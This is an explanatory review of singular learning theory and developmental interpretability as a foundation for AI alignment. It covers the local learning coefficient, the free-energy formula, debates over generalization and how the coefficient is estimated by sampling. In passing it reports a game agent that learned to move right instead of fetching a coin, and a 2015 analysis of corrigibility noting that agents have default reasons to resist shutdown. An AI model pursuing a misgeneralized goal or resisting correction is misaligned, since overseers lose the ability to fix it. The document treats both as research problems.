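# Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability: how well tested are they as a formal basis for AI alignment?

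## What the program claims and how to judge it

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian learning proceeds in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators over about twenty years. Developmental interpretability is a research program, begun in 2023, that applies the theory to networks while they train. Its researchers measure the geometry around a network's parameters at successive points in training and read changes in it as signs that new internal structure has formed. They hope to provide a mathematical basis for AI alignment, the problem of making sure that an AI system is trying to do what people want.

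### Networks, training and the posterior

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest networks have trillions of them, according to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians. Training sets these numbers. The designers choose a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token.

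Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves the parameters downhill: w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of all parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, which makes the slope noisy, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Engineers save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints.

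The loss landscape treats the loss as a height over the space of all parameter settings, and training follows a path through it. In a neural network, each low point belongs to a continuous set of settings with the same loss. For example, suppose a neuron passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going in and halving the weights going out leaves the network's function unchanged. Any other positive factor works too, so a whole curve of settings shares one loss. This freedom is called degeneracy, and a model that has it is singular. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet calls this kind of degeneracy boring because every such network has it. The theory is interesting because other degeneracies differ from one solution to another.

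Most of the networks relevant here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector of numbers for each token in the text, and its layers read from these vectors and add to them. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head scores every position it can read from, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds in a weighted mix of the information from those positions. Other blocks, placed between the attention layers, process each position separately. To test whether a head matters, researchers ablate it, which means they set its output to zero or replace it with an average value, then measure how much worse the predictions get.

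Gradient descent ends at one setting of the parameters, whereas a Bayesian learner keeps all of them and assigns each a weight. To get the weights, it multiplies a prior φ(w), the plausibility of each setting before any data, by the probability of the data under that setting. With n examples and a loss that is a negative log-probability, the result is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss. Scaled to sum to one, this is the Bayesian posterior. As data accumulate, the posterior tightens smoothly around a single point in classical models but can jump between regions in singular ones. Watanabe's free-energy formula predicts when these jumps happen from the tradeoff between a region's loss and its degeneracy. Nobody trains a large network this way, because computing the posterior exactly is intractable.

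### From algebraic geometry to alignment

Watanabe set out the theory in a 2009 monograph, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Statisticians already use a criterion derived from the theory to compare models well outside deep learning. Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, recalls opening the book and deciding that it could not possibly be true. When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel later wrote to ask what the theory could contribute to alignment, Murfet replied that he did not think it was useful. He changed his mind after reading more of the alignment literature, and by mid-2023 he had sketched an analogy with developmental biology, in which one understands an organism by following how it grew.

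A two-week summit in Berkeley brought the singular learning theory and alignment communities together. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced it for 19 June to 1 July, with a week of live-streamed tutorials and a week of research talks. On 12 July, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) set out the research agenda in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They proposed to organize the study of networks around phase transitions, sudden changes during training in which new structure appears. In October the same circle founded a research group, Timaeus, with a $142,000 grant. By February 2025 Timaeus had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. Many of the program's papers come from Timaeus and its Melbourne collaborators, so results from other researchers are especially valuable as evidence.

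### The chain of claims

The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) is the program's fullest statement of its case. It argues that training data shape the loss landscape, that the landscape's geometry shapes learning, that learning builds internal structure, and that this structure determines how the network behaves on new inputs. These four claims have been tested to very different degrees.

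The claim that training data shapes the loss landscape is nearly true by definition, because the loss is an average over the training examples, so different examples give different losses. It is still an open question which patterns in the data produce which features of the landscape.

The claim about geometry and learning is a theorem for Bayesian learning but a conjecture for SGD. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* conjectures that most of the sudden changes seen in training are genuine phase transitions in Watanabe's sense, on the grounds that the same landscape governs both processes. Murfet acknowledges in the interview that no rigorous argument yet justifies the step from Bayesian learning to SGD. In her review of the agenda, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy named this as one of two missing pieces, along with an explanation of what distinguishes neural architectures from arbitrary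 singular models.

It is widely accepted that learning builds internal structure. The program's hypothesis was that the important structures mostly form during transitions, and its founders acknowledged several ways it could fail. Only a few important structures might form in transitions, transitions might happen too often for anyone to sort them, each might involve most of the network, or the structures might be too isolated to explain the network as a whole. When it launched, Timaeus said the strongest critique it knew of was that no one could yet say how common transitions are or whether they make a good target for alignment.

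Finally, the program requires that researchers be able to use measurements of a network's structure, taken before deployment, to predict what it will do on untested inputs. This is stronger than the claim that structure determines behavior, which is trivially true because a network outputs whatever its internals compute. Confirming the earlier claims would not establish that such predictions are possible, even if SGD followed the Bayesian account exactly.

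### Why alignment researchers want it

Developers mostly align language models by fine-tuning them on examples of good conduct or on human judgments of their answers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe all such methods as indirect programming: the developer edits the data and hopes that the right mechanism forms inside the model. But more than one mechanism usually fits the data. Levine repeats a standard example, in which an agent was trained in a video game to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right instead. It scored perfectly in training and would have passed a held-out test with the coin in the usual place, so the mistake showed only when someone moved the coin.

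If developers could reliably trace how training data shapes a model's internal structure and how that structure shapes its behavior, they could catch such a mistake without having to think of moving the coin. They might also be able to tell whether safety training has changed the model deeply or has only made a shallow change that later training can undo.

The position paper considers the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far, since machine learning reached its present abilities with almost no theory of this kind. The authors respond with an analogy to the steam engine. Tinkerers built the first ones, but thermodynamics became necessary when engineers pushed pressures and temperatures to extremes and people died. This is a fair reason to want a theory, but it isn't evidence that singular learning theory is the right one. Thermodynamics helped engineers because they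 could measure its quantities, such as pressure and temperature, on a working engine. A theory of alignment similarly needs quantities that can be measured in working networks.

### Two earlier attempts

Two older pieces of alignment research show how much this can matter. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula. They showed a person two clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then trained a neural network to learn a reward r̂ that explained the answers, assuming that people prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over each clip. Meanwhile, they trained the agent to maximize r̂.

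"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports tests of this method on Atari games and simulated robots. The true scores were known but hidden from the agent, so the results could be checked against them. The paper compares the method with ordinary training on the true score and with training on feedback from a simulated judge that made no errors. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which took between 30 minutes and five hours in all. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned a backflip, for which nobody had a reward formula. The paper also reports tests with parts of the method removed one at a time, which showed that its way of choosing clips for people to judge had hurt performance on some tasks.

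Developers later applied the approach to language models, where it became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes safety fine-tuning, by reinforcement learning or supervised examples, as a core component of modern language models. It also describes the effects as fragile, because later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can bring suppressed behavior back. So the method became standard practice without solving the problem it was meant for.

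The other case began from theory. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers step in to correct it, even though a rational agent has default reasons to resist. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) had released the work in October 2014 as the start of a new problem area. Soares and colleagues considered an agent that maximizes a utility function, a rule assigning a number to every outcome, and asked which function would make it shut down safely when someone presses a button. The agent should neither prevent the press nor cause it, and it should pass this behavior on to any subsystem it creates. No proposal met all these requirements, and Soares and colleagues left the problem "wide-open".

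Theorists have kept working on it. *Human Control* (2023) formally defines one variant, shutdown instructability, and proves that it implies appropriate shutdown behavior and the avoidance of harm to users. But the 2015 analysis starts from an explicit utility function, which developers don't write for a language model. They have parameters and training data, and the analysis doesn't specify anything they could compute from either.

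Two cases picked in hindsight cannot establish a rule. Christiano and colleagues also offered a training method that a company could adopt without understanding anything further, an advantage that singular learning theory lacks. Still, the contrast suggests what to require of a formalism meant to last.

### The two tests

The first test is empirical contact, the degree to which the theory's quantities have met with measurement. It has four grades.

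1. Measured. Researchers can compute the quantity on an actual network, and repeated runs agree.
2. Checked. Where mathematicians know the exact value, the measurement matches it.
3. Predictive. Someone used the theory to forecast a result that could have come out otherwise. Finding a plateau in a curve and then looking for a story to fit it earns much less credit.
4. Additive. The quantity reveals something that cheaper measures miss, such as the loss itself or the Fisher information, which captures how fast a network's predictions change as its parameters move.

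The last grade is easy to neglect. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda warns that researchers fool themselves very easily without an objective task, and that even a true insight may be useless. Keeping the grades separate also helps explain a disagreement about how far the program has come. In February 2025 Timaeus wrote that its papers had validated the theory's scientific soundness within deep learning, but left open whether the techniques would reach frontier models or improve safety. In September 2026 Levine, who thanks a Timaeus founder in his acknowledgments, still described the validation as preliminary and the networks as relatively small. Both can be right if Timaeus was referring to measurement and early predictions and Levine expects more than that.

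The second test is how closely a result's setting matches real training in model size, data, optimizer and training phase. The small language models in which Murfet and his colleagues first reported developmental stages had about three million parameters, and the largest networks have hundreds of thousands of times as many. Data range from invented tasks, such as addition modulo a prime, to the mixture of prose, code and conversation that a commercial model learns from. Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner, while laboratories train models with variants of SGD.

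Training phase may prove the hardest of the four. A deployed model first learns to predict text and then goes through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where developers instill much of its safety behavior. Watanabe's central theorem assumes independent samples from a fixed source, but in reinforcement learning the model's own actions help produce the data it learns from next, so the source shifts as the model changes. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this as a further challenge that any foundation for alignment must meet.

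## The formula that predicts sudden changes in learning

Watanabe's formula weighs a region's loss against its degeneracy, which the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures by volume. Volume reflects both the directions in which the parameters can move freely and those along which the loss rises very slowly, which a count of free directions would miss.

### Degeneracy as a volume

Take a parameter setting w* at the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape and draw a small ball around it. Pick a tolerance ε and collect every setting in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. Call the volume of that set V(ε). As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks too, and it shrinks more slowly where the valley is more degenerate. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted a theorem of Watanabe's to define the LLC as the number λ for which, as ε goes to zero,

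V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number that adds a slow logarithmic correction, which vanishes when m = 1. The loss in this definition is the average over everything the data source could produce, not over a particular training set.

With one parameter and the loss w², the loss is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. With the loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10.

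With two parameters, u and v, and the loss (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The low-loss set is a strip along the line u + v = 0, with a fixed length and a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2, the same as for a single parameter w with loss w². If the loss is instead u² + v², its only minimum is at u = v = 0, so the low-loss set is a disc of area πε and the LLC is 1.

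The loss u²v² is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so its minima form a cross along the two axes. Inside the square where u and v run from −1 to 1, the area with loss below ε is 4ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The logarithmic term dominates for small ε, which gives an LLC of 1/2 with multiplicity 2.

| Loss | Parameters d | d/2 | LLC λ | Multiplicity m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
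| w⁴ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| u² + v² | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v² | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

The d/2 column gives the classical value of the LLC, λ. A model is regular if every parameter setting gives different predictions and the Fisher information is positive in every direction. Its loss is bowl-shaped around each minimum, so λ = d/2 at all of them. In a singular model, λ depends on the data as well as the architecture, and it can be much lower than d/2 and differ from one minimum to another.

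Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC in terms of information, as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when one halves an already small error. The overall size of the valley affects the constant c but not λ. They also proved that a smooth, invertible change of variables doesn't change the LLC, so it doesn't depend on superficial choices about how to write the parameters.

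### From volume to free energy

The posterior weight of a region is the integral of φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) over the region, where n is again the number of examples. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of that integral, so lowering F by 1 multiplies the weight by about 2.7.

A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. Factor out exp(−n·Lₙ(w*)), the contribution at the bottom of the valley. What remains under the integral is exp(−n × excess loss), which is close to 1 where the excess loss is far below 1/n and close to zero where it is far above. So the integral comes to roughly the volume of settings with excess loss below 1/n. By the volume law, that is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives

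F ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + constant.

The argument leaves out the random differences between the loss on the training set and the loss on the whole source. Most of the hard mathematics in Watanabe's proof goes into controlling them.

n·Lₙ(w*) measures accuracy and grows in proportion to the amount of data. λ·log n penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly. The log log term hardly grows, since log log n is only about 2.6 at a million examples. The constant includes the effects of the prior and the overall size of the valley.

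The loss u²v² shows how little the log log term can matter. Away from the crossing point, the LLC is still 1/2 but the multiplicity is 1, so the crossing has only about log n times more posterior weight than other points on the cross, or 14 times more at a million examples. In the discussion under *My impression of singular learning theory*, one commenter used this loss, for a model that computes f(x) = uvx, as a case where the theory makes a prediction that informal arguments about broad valleys do not. The post's author asked why it should matter, since every point on the cross computes the same function and the difference in posterior weight therefore doesn't help predict the network's behavior. That is a fair reply for this example, but the formula becomes interesting when the competing regions compute different functions.

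In a regular model, λ·log n becomes (d/2)·log n and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalizes a model for its number of parameters. Every minimum then has the same penalty, so complexity cannot move the posterior from one minimum to another. In a singular model, regions can differ in how they trade accuracy against complexity. Liam Carroll's tutorial series, which opens with *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, bases its account of phase transitions on this difference.

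### A worked transition

Suppose a model has two good solutions, A and B. B's loss is lower by 0.01, but its LLC is higher by 5. Leaving out the smaller terms,

F(B) − F(A) = −0.01·n + 5·log n.

With 1,000 examples the difference is +24.5, so A has about 45 billion times the weight of B. At 3,500 examples A still has 330 times the weight of B. The two have equal weight near n = 4,170, and by 5,000 examples B has about 1,660 times the weight of A. Nearly all the weight therefore moves from A to B while the dataset grows by less than half. If the settings between A and B have high loss, the posterior never concentrates there during the shift.

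The formula predicts first that, as data accumulate, the posterior should jump toward solutions with lower loss and higher LLC. This is because a difference in loss is multiplied by n, the number of examples, while a difference in LLC is multiplied only by log n. A solution with both lower loss and lower LLC would have been favored from early on, so there would be no jump to it. The second prediction is that, between solutions with equal loss on the data, the posterior should prefer the one with the lower LLC. The odds in its favor are about n to the power of the difference in LLC, so with 1,000 examples and a difference of 1, they are about 1,000 to 1.

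These predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, as the test of empirical contact requires. To check them, researchers also have to estimate the LLC by sampling, since its exact value is unknown for most networks, and find out whether gradient descent behaves like the posterior at all.

### Does the formula explain generalization?

Early introductions to the theory for alignment researchers linked the LLC to generalization, which is how well a network does on examples it has not seen. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Jesse Hoogland described a kind of internal model selection, in which a network finds singularities that use fewer effective parameters and favor simpler functions that generalize further.

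Joar Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theorems do not support this. He starts from the usual puzzle of why neural networks generalize. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, can express a vast number of functions that fit the training images but fail on new ones. Redundant parameters cannot fully explain why it generalizes, since the same network can often fit the training images together with randomly labeled test images. So the network must have a bias toward functions that generalize, and a theory of generalization has to explain where that bias comes from.

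Skalse's counterexample is a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃·x + θ₄θ₅θ₆·x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀·x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅·x⁴.

The learner is given one data point, x = 1 and y = 1. The constant function 1 fits it, and so do x, x², x³ and x⁴. Most people would guess the constant. But the coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five parameters, and many combinations of their values give the same function. Skalse concluded that the more complicated solution has the lower LLC. If so, the learner is biased toward complexity even though it satisfies the theory's assumptions.

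The example doesn't quite work as written. Murfet remarked at the time that he wasn't sure which solution had the lower LLC. By the volume law, all five have an LLC of 5/2 if the inputs vary and one of the five polynomials is the truth. The loss near the true polynomial then behaves like a sum of squared errors in the five coefficients, which share no parameters, so their LLCs add. Each coefficient contributes 1/2. If it equals 1, the loss there is an ordinary valley with some free directions, and if it equals zero, the loss is a squared product that behaves like u²v². Only the multiplicities differ, 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favors the constant.

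But the example is easy to repair by replacing the product in front of x⁴ with 1 + s³, where s is a single parameter. The coefficient is 1 when s = 0, and its squared error is s⁶, which has an LLC of only 1/6. The total LLC of the x⁴ solution is now about 2.17, while that of the constant stays at 2.5, so the posterior prefers x⁴ when both fit equally well. Skalse is still right that the theorems allow a complicated function to have a low LLC. Murfet conceded this without needing a particular example. He answered that the LLC measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model, and was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself.

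Defenders of the theory called the polynomial model pathological. One commenter pointed out that its symmetries are the same everywhere in parameter space, whereas the interesting symmetries of a neural network exist only at some parameter settings. When two neighboring straight pieces of a network's output line up, for example, the boundary between them can slide without changing the function. A simpler function has more of these hidden boundaries, so its parameters can vary more without changing it. Skalse agreed that the example was pathological and thought that a low LLC almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks. But he objected that this is an extra assumption about networks, which doesn't follow from Watanabe's theorems.

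### Two questions about generalization

Murfet's reply split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than seem necessary can generalize at all, given that classical criteria penalize every parameter. The second is why neural networks, out of all such models, actually do generalize on real data. He thought singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question. Researchers still had to show that the large-data limit is appropriate, that Bayesian error matches the test error engineers measure, and that some technical conditions hold. On the second question, he conceded that the theory gave no deep reason. Researchers did not know what distinguishes neural networks from singular models in general, or what makes a dataset natural.

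Skalse replied that this was his criticism, adding, "I could not have described it better myself." Murfet said he had met people, including some at the Berkeley meeting, who believed the theory had settled why networks generalize. He called Skalse's criticism of the messaging fair.

He did claim that the theory reduces the problem to a smaller one. Draw one parameter setting at random from the posterior. By Watanabe's theorems its expected loss on new data is about

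L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss available and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second quantity that comes out of the theory. So the question of why networks generalize becomes the question of why L₀, λ and ν are low for networks on natural data. Murfet said he didn't know much about that. Skalse accepted the reduction as real but preferred another route, which is to study the map from parameters to functions directly. On his account, simple functions occupy exponentially more of a network's parameter space than complicated ones, and training resembles a random draw from the settings that fit the data. If that is right, he argued, the machinery of singular learning theory is unnecessary for this purpose.

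Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's separate claim that the theory abstracts away from the prior and from the map between parameters and functions. Foré answered that the learning coefficient is computed from both, together with the true distribution. He also pointed to Watanabe's result that the expected error of the full Bayesian prediction, which averages over the whole posterior, approaches λ/n. This is consistent with the free energy, where adding one more example raises λ·log n by about λ/n. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, the expected loss would be about 0.005 higher than that of the true distribution. Foré found this a very satisfying statement about generalization, though it applies to a kind of learning that few deep learning practitioners use.

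Foré is right about the definition, and Skalse's wording was too strong. But a theorem that holds for every such map cannot by itself explain what is special about the maps neural networks use. Someone has to compute or measure λ for networks and show that it is low on the data people care about.

### Does the large-data limit apply?

All of these results describe what happens as n grows without bound while the model stays fixed. Skalse thought this limit was the wrong thing to study, because classical learning theory already guarantees that a well-behaved learner does well with enough data, and the puzzle is how learners do well with little. He also worried about the theory's requirement that the loss be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point. Networks whose neurons switch abruptly from outputting zero to passing on their input don't meet this condition.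 An analytic approximation may be close to the true loss but have a different shape at a singularity, which is where the shape matters most in the limit.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has worked with the theory's quantities himself, developed the objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that the prediction is correct once n is large enough, but doubts whether n gets that large for any realistic network. Networks have so many parameters that the terms the formula neglects can be enormous, and in the worst case the amount of data needed grows exponentially with some power of the parameter count.

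The worked transition, which left out the constant term, shows how this could happen. Suppose A's valley is 1% wider than B's in each of 1,000 directions. Its volume is then about 21,000 times larger, which lowers its free energy by 10 units and moves the transition from 4,170 examples to about 5,280. With a million directions, the same 1% lowers A's free energy by nearly 10,000 units, and the transition moves to about a million examples. At that point the difference in LLC contributes only 69 units. The formula is still true in the limit, but a prediction of the transition from λ alone would be off by a factor of more than 200.

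Vaintrob's other worry is that singularities are fragile. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.001·w² has an LLC of exactly 1/2, because the w² term dominates close enough to zero. But for any tolerance well above one in a million, the w⁴ term dominates and the volume shrinks as if the LLC were 1/4. With far fewer than a million examples, the correct value to use is therefore 1/4, the LLC of the nearby singularity w⁴, rather than the exact LLC. Real losses probably contain many small terms like this, since a network only approximates what it learns.

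Vaintrob offered two cases where he thinks the prediction fails. One is a network that learns addition modulo a prime. An analysis that treats each neuron as a random draw from a common distribution matches experiments on this network. In that analysis, the leading term of the free energy doesn't come from near any singularity, and its coefficient is irrational, whereas Watanabe's λ must be rational. The other case is a linear network that learns to write a matrix as a product of two others. The theory makes a sharp prediction if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In the weight matrices of real networks, these values fall gradually toward zero. Vaintrob reports that setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though he left out most of the calculation.

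In his answer to Skalse, Murfet said that whether an asymptotic formula works at a given amount of data is an empirical question, "not something that is settled at the blackboard". He said the free-energy formula had worked surprisingly well with fairly little data in a toy network, but left open whether it would do so for large language models. The same argument came up in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, where a defender of the theory noted that physicists use such expansions all the time and use experiments to find out where they hold. A sceptic replied that one can also work out particular cases on paper, and guessed that networks generalize well before the terms in λ become the largest.

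The question does seem to be empirical, but that leaves the theory's users to supply the evidence. Success in a toy network with few parameters is weak evidence about a network with billions, because the neglected terms can grow with the parameter count. Beren Millidge suggested a way around this in *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025). Large networks stop training well short of a minimum, and the noise in each small batch obscures small differences in loss. Nearly flat regions are therefore flat in practice, and similar arguments about volume might apply at that coarser scale. Millidge offered this as a quick thought from outside the field. It would preserve the reasoning about volume, but the relevant quantity would be the volume at some finite tolerance, not the exact LLC.

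Vaintrob draws a similar distinction. He admires much of the experimental work done under the theory's name, and argues that its measurements are thermodynamic quantities that make sense whether or not a singularity controls them. If he is right, an estimated LLC could be useful even where Watanabe's formula fails, so its usefulness would be poor evidence for the formula.

### What is left of the claim about generalization

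A Bayesian learner with many parameters can still generalize well, because its error depends on λ, which can be far below d/2. The defender in the later thread thought that knowing this would have saved theorists years of confusion, but said in the same comment that the theory does not explain why networks trained by SGD generalize.

There is also a plausible reason why simpler functions in networks would have a lower λ. Suppose a network with three neurons generated the data and the learner has four. The learner can copy one neuron and divide the work between the two copies in any proportion, or set the spare neuron's output weight to zero, which lets its input weights take any value. Each option adds degeneracy, and neither would be available if the data required all four neurons. So data from a smaller network should give a lower LLC. A commenter put this argument to Skalse, who thought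 it could probably be made into a proof, given the assumption that small networks are good descriptions of the world, which nobody in the exchange had proved.

Even a complete proof would cover only new examples from the same source as the training data, since that is what the λ/n law describes. The agent that learned to move right instead of fetching the coin generalized perfectly to such examples. Alignment also requires explaining what happens when the coin moves, and researchers in the program look for that explanation in the structure that forms during training. Murfet told Skalse that he saw the theory as less valuable for the generalization puzzle than for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful for the latter.

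## How the local learning coefficient is estimated

Nobody can directly measure the volume of a low-loss region in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by moving the parameters randomly around a checkpoint and recording the average rise in loss. A small rise means that many nearby parameter settings also have low loss, so the LLC is low.

The volume law explains why this works. Suppose a sampler visits each setting with probability proportional to exp(−t·E), where E is the setting's excess loss and t is a number the experimenter chooses. If we ignore the law's logarithmic factor, the average excess loss is exactly λ/t, so multiplying it by t gives λ. For example, the loss w⁴ has an LLC of 1/4, so the average loss at t = 1,000 would be 0.00025.

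In the estimator, t is nβ. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampler concentrates on weights with low loss. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and smaller values flatten it. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n because Watanabe had proved that, at this value, the average of n·Lₙ(w) and the free energy have the same two leading terms, n·Lₙ(w*) and λ·log n. Subtracting n·Lₙ(w*) from the average and dividing by log n therefore leaves λ.

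### The procedure

1. Choose a checkpoint w*, ideally at a local minimum of the loss, and compute its loss Lₙ(w*).
2. Define the localized posterior, which is proportional to exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²). The second term pulls the sampler back toward w*. Its weight γ is the localization strength.
3. Start at w* and run stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step adds (ε/2)·[−nβ·∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w* − w)] to the parameters, plus random noise of variance ε in each one. Here ε is the step size and Lₘ is the loss on a random batch of m examples.
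4. Discard the early steps, called the burn-in, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the checkpoint's loss.
6. Multiply by nβ.

The estimate is λ̂ = nβ·(average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)). For example, if nβ is 1,000, the checkpoint's loss is 2.00 and the average loss along the chain is 2.05, the estimate is 50.

An SGLD step is an ordinary training step with added noise and a pull toward the starting weights. The sampler already computes the batch loss to get the gradient, so Lau and colleagues reuse it when averaging the loss. An estimate therefore takes about as much compute as training for the same number of steps.

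### A case that can be solved exactly

Suppose the excess loss is ½(μ₁x₁² + μ₂x₂² + …), where xᵢ is the displacement from the checkpoint in direction i and μᵢ is the curvature in that direction. The localized posterior is then a Gaussian in which xᵢ has variance 1/(nβμᵢ + γ). Putting these variances into the average loss and multiplying by nβ gives the value that a perfect sampler would return:

λ̂ = ½ · Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ).

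One example has three directions, with curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0, and uses γ = 1. The true LLC is 1, because each curved direction contributes one half and the flat direction contributes nothing.

| Curvature | True contribution | Estimate at nβ = 100 | Estimate at nβ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.495 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.745 | 0.995 |

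The estimator has limited resolution. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is far above γ/(nβ), half if its curvature equals that value, and hardly at all if its curvature is far below it. Lowering γ to 0.01 would improve the estimate as much as raising nβ to 10,000, since only their ratio matters here. But γ cannot be zero, because nothing else holds the sampler near the checkpoint in the flat direction.

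So even a perfect sampler measures the loss landscape at a particular scale, and its estimate approaches the exact LLC only as nβ/γ grows. This is close to the quantity Vaintrob and Millidge suggested would be relevant, a volume at some finite tolerance.

### Choosing the settings

Lau and colleagues found that the step size is the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain doesn't get far enough from the checkpoint and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the loss diverge. To detect these errors, they borrow a check from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older sampler that computes each gradient on the full dataset. MALA computes an acceptance probability for each proposed step and rejects some steps, which cancels the numerical error. Lau and colleagues compute the probability without rejecting any steps,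 and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average means the steps are too large. They advise increasing the step size in that case, which looks like a slip because it contradicts their own explanation.

The chain starts at a local minimum of the loss, and its loss rises before settling at a typical level. Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising and discarding the samples before that point. In many of their experiments, they discarded the first 90% of each chain. Larger batches make the gradients and losses less noisy but require more computation. Running several independent chains shows how much of the result is due to sampling error.

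The theoretical value of nβ is n/log n, or about 72,000 for a million examples, but researchers often treat nβ as a free setting. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a study of small transformers, chose nβ = 30 after trying a grid of values for ε and nβ on a few checkpoints and inspecting the resulting estimates and loss curves. It used eight chains per checkpoint, and the estimates for each training run took about an hour on one specialized chip. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) proposes an estimator that needs no tuning of β and reports that it matches Watanabe's on average with less variance.

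Lau and colleagues suggest a γ between 1 and 10 when there are problems with the chains. A much larger value overwhelms the gradient and makes the sampler insensitive to the loss landscape. In practice, γ has varied widely. The table lists the settings for the small transformers and three that Lau and colleagues used. The last two columns are calculated from these settings for a direction in which the loss is perfectly flat. They give the variance that the pull would eventually allow, 1/γ, and the variance that the chain has reached when it ends.

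| Network | Step size ε | Steps | Batch | γ | Variance allowed | Variance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear networks, about 100 million parameters | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| ResNet18, an image classifier | 2×10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 2,048 | 1 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Digit classifier, 1.9 million parameters | 10⁻⁵ | 400 | 512 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Small transformers | 5×10⁻⁵ | 4,000 | 1,024 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.2 |

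Except in the digit classifier, the chain ended long before the pull had any real effect in flat directions, so the sampler stayed near the checkpoint because it stopped early. The number of steps is therefore part of the definition of what these experiments measured, just as γ is in the formula. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) describes the question of what determines the region a chain explores as central to explaining why these samplers work.

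### Checks against known answers

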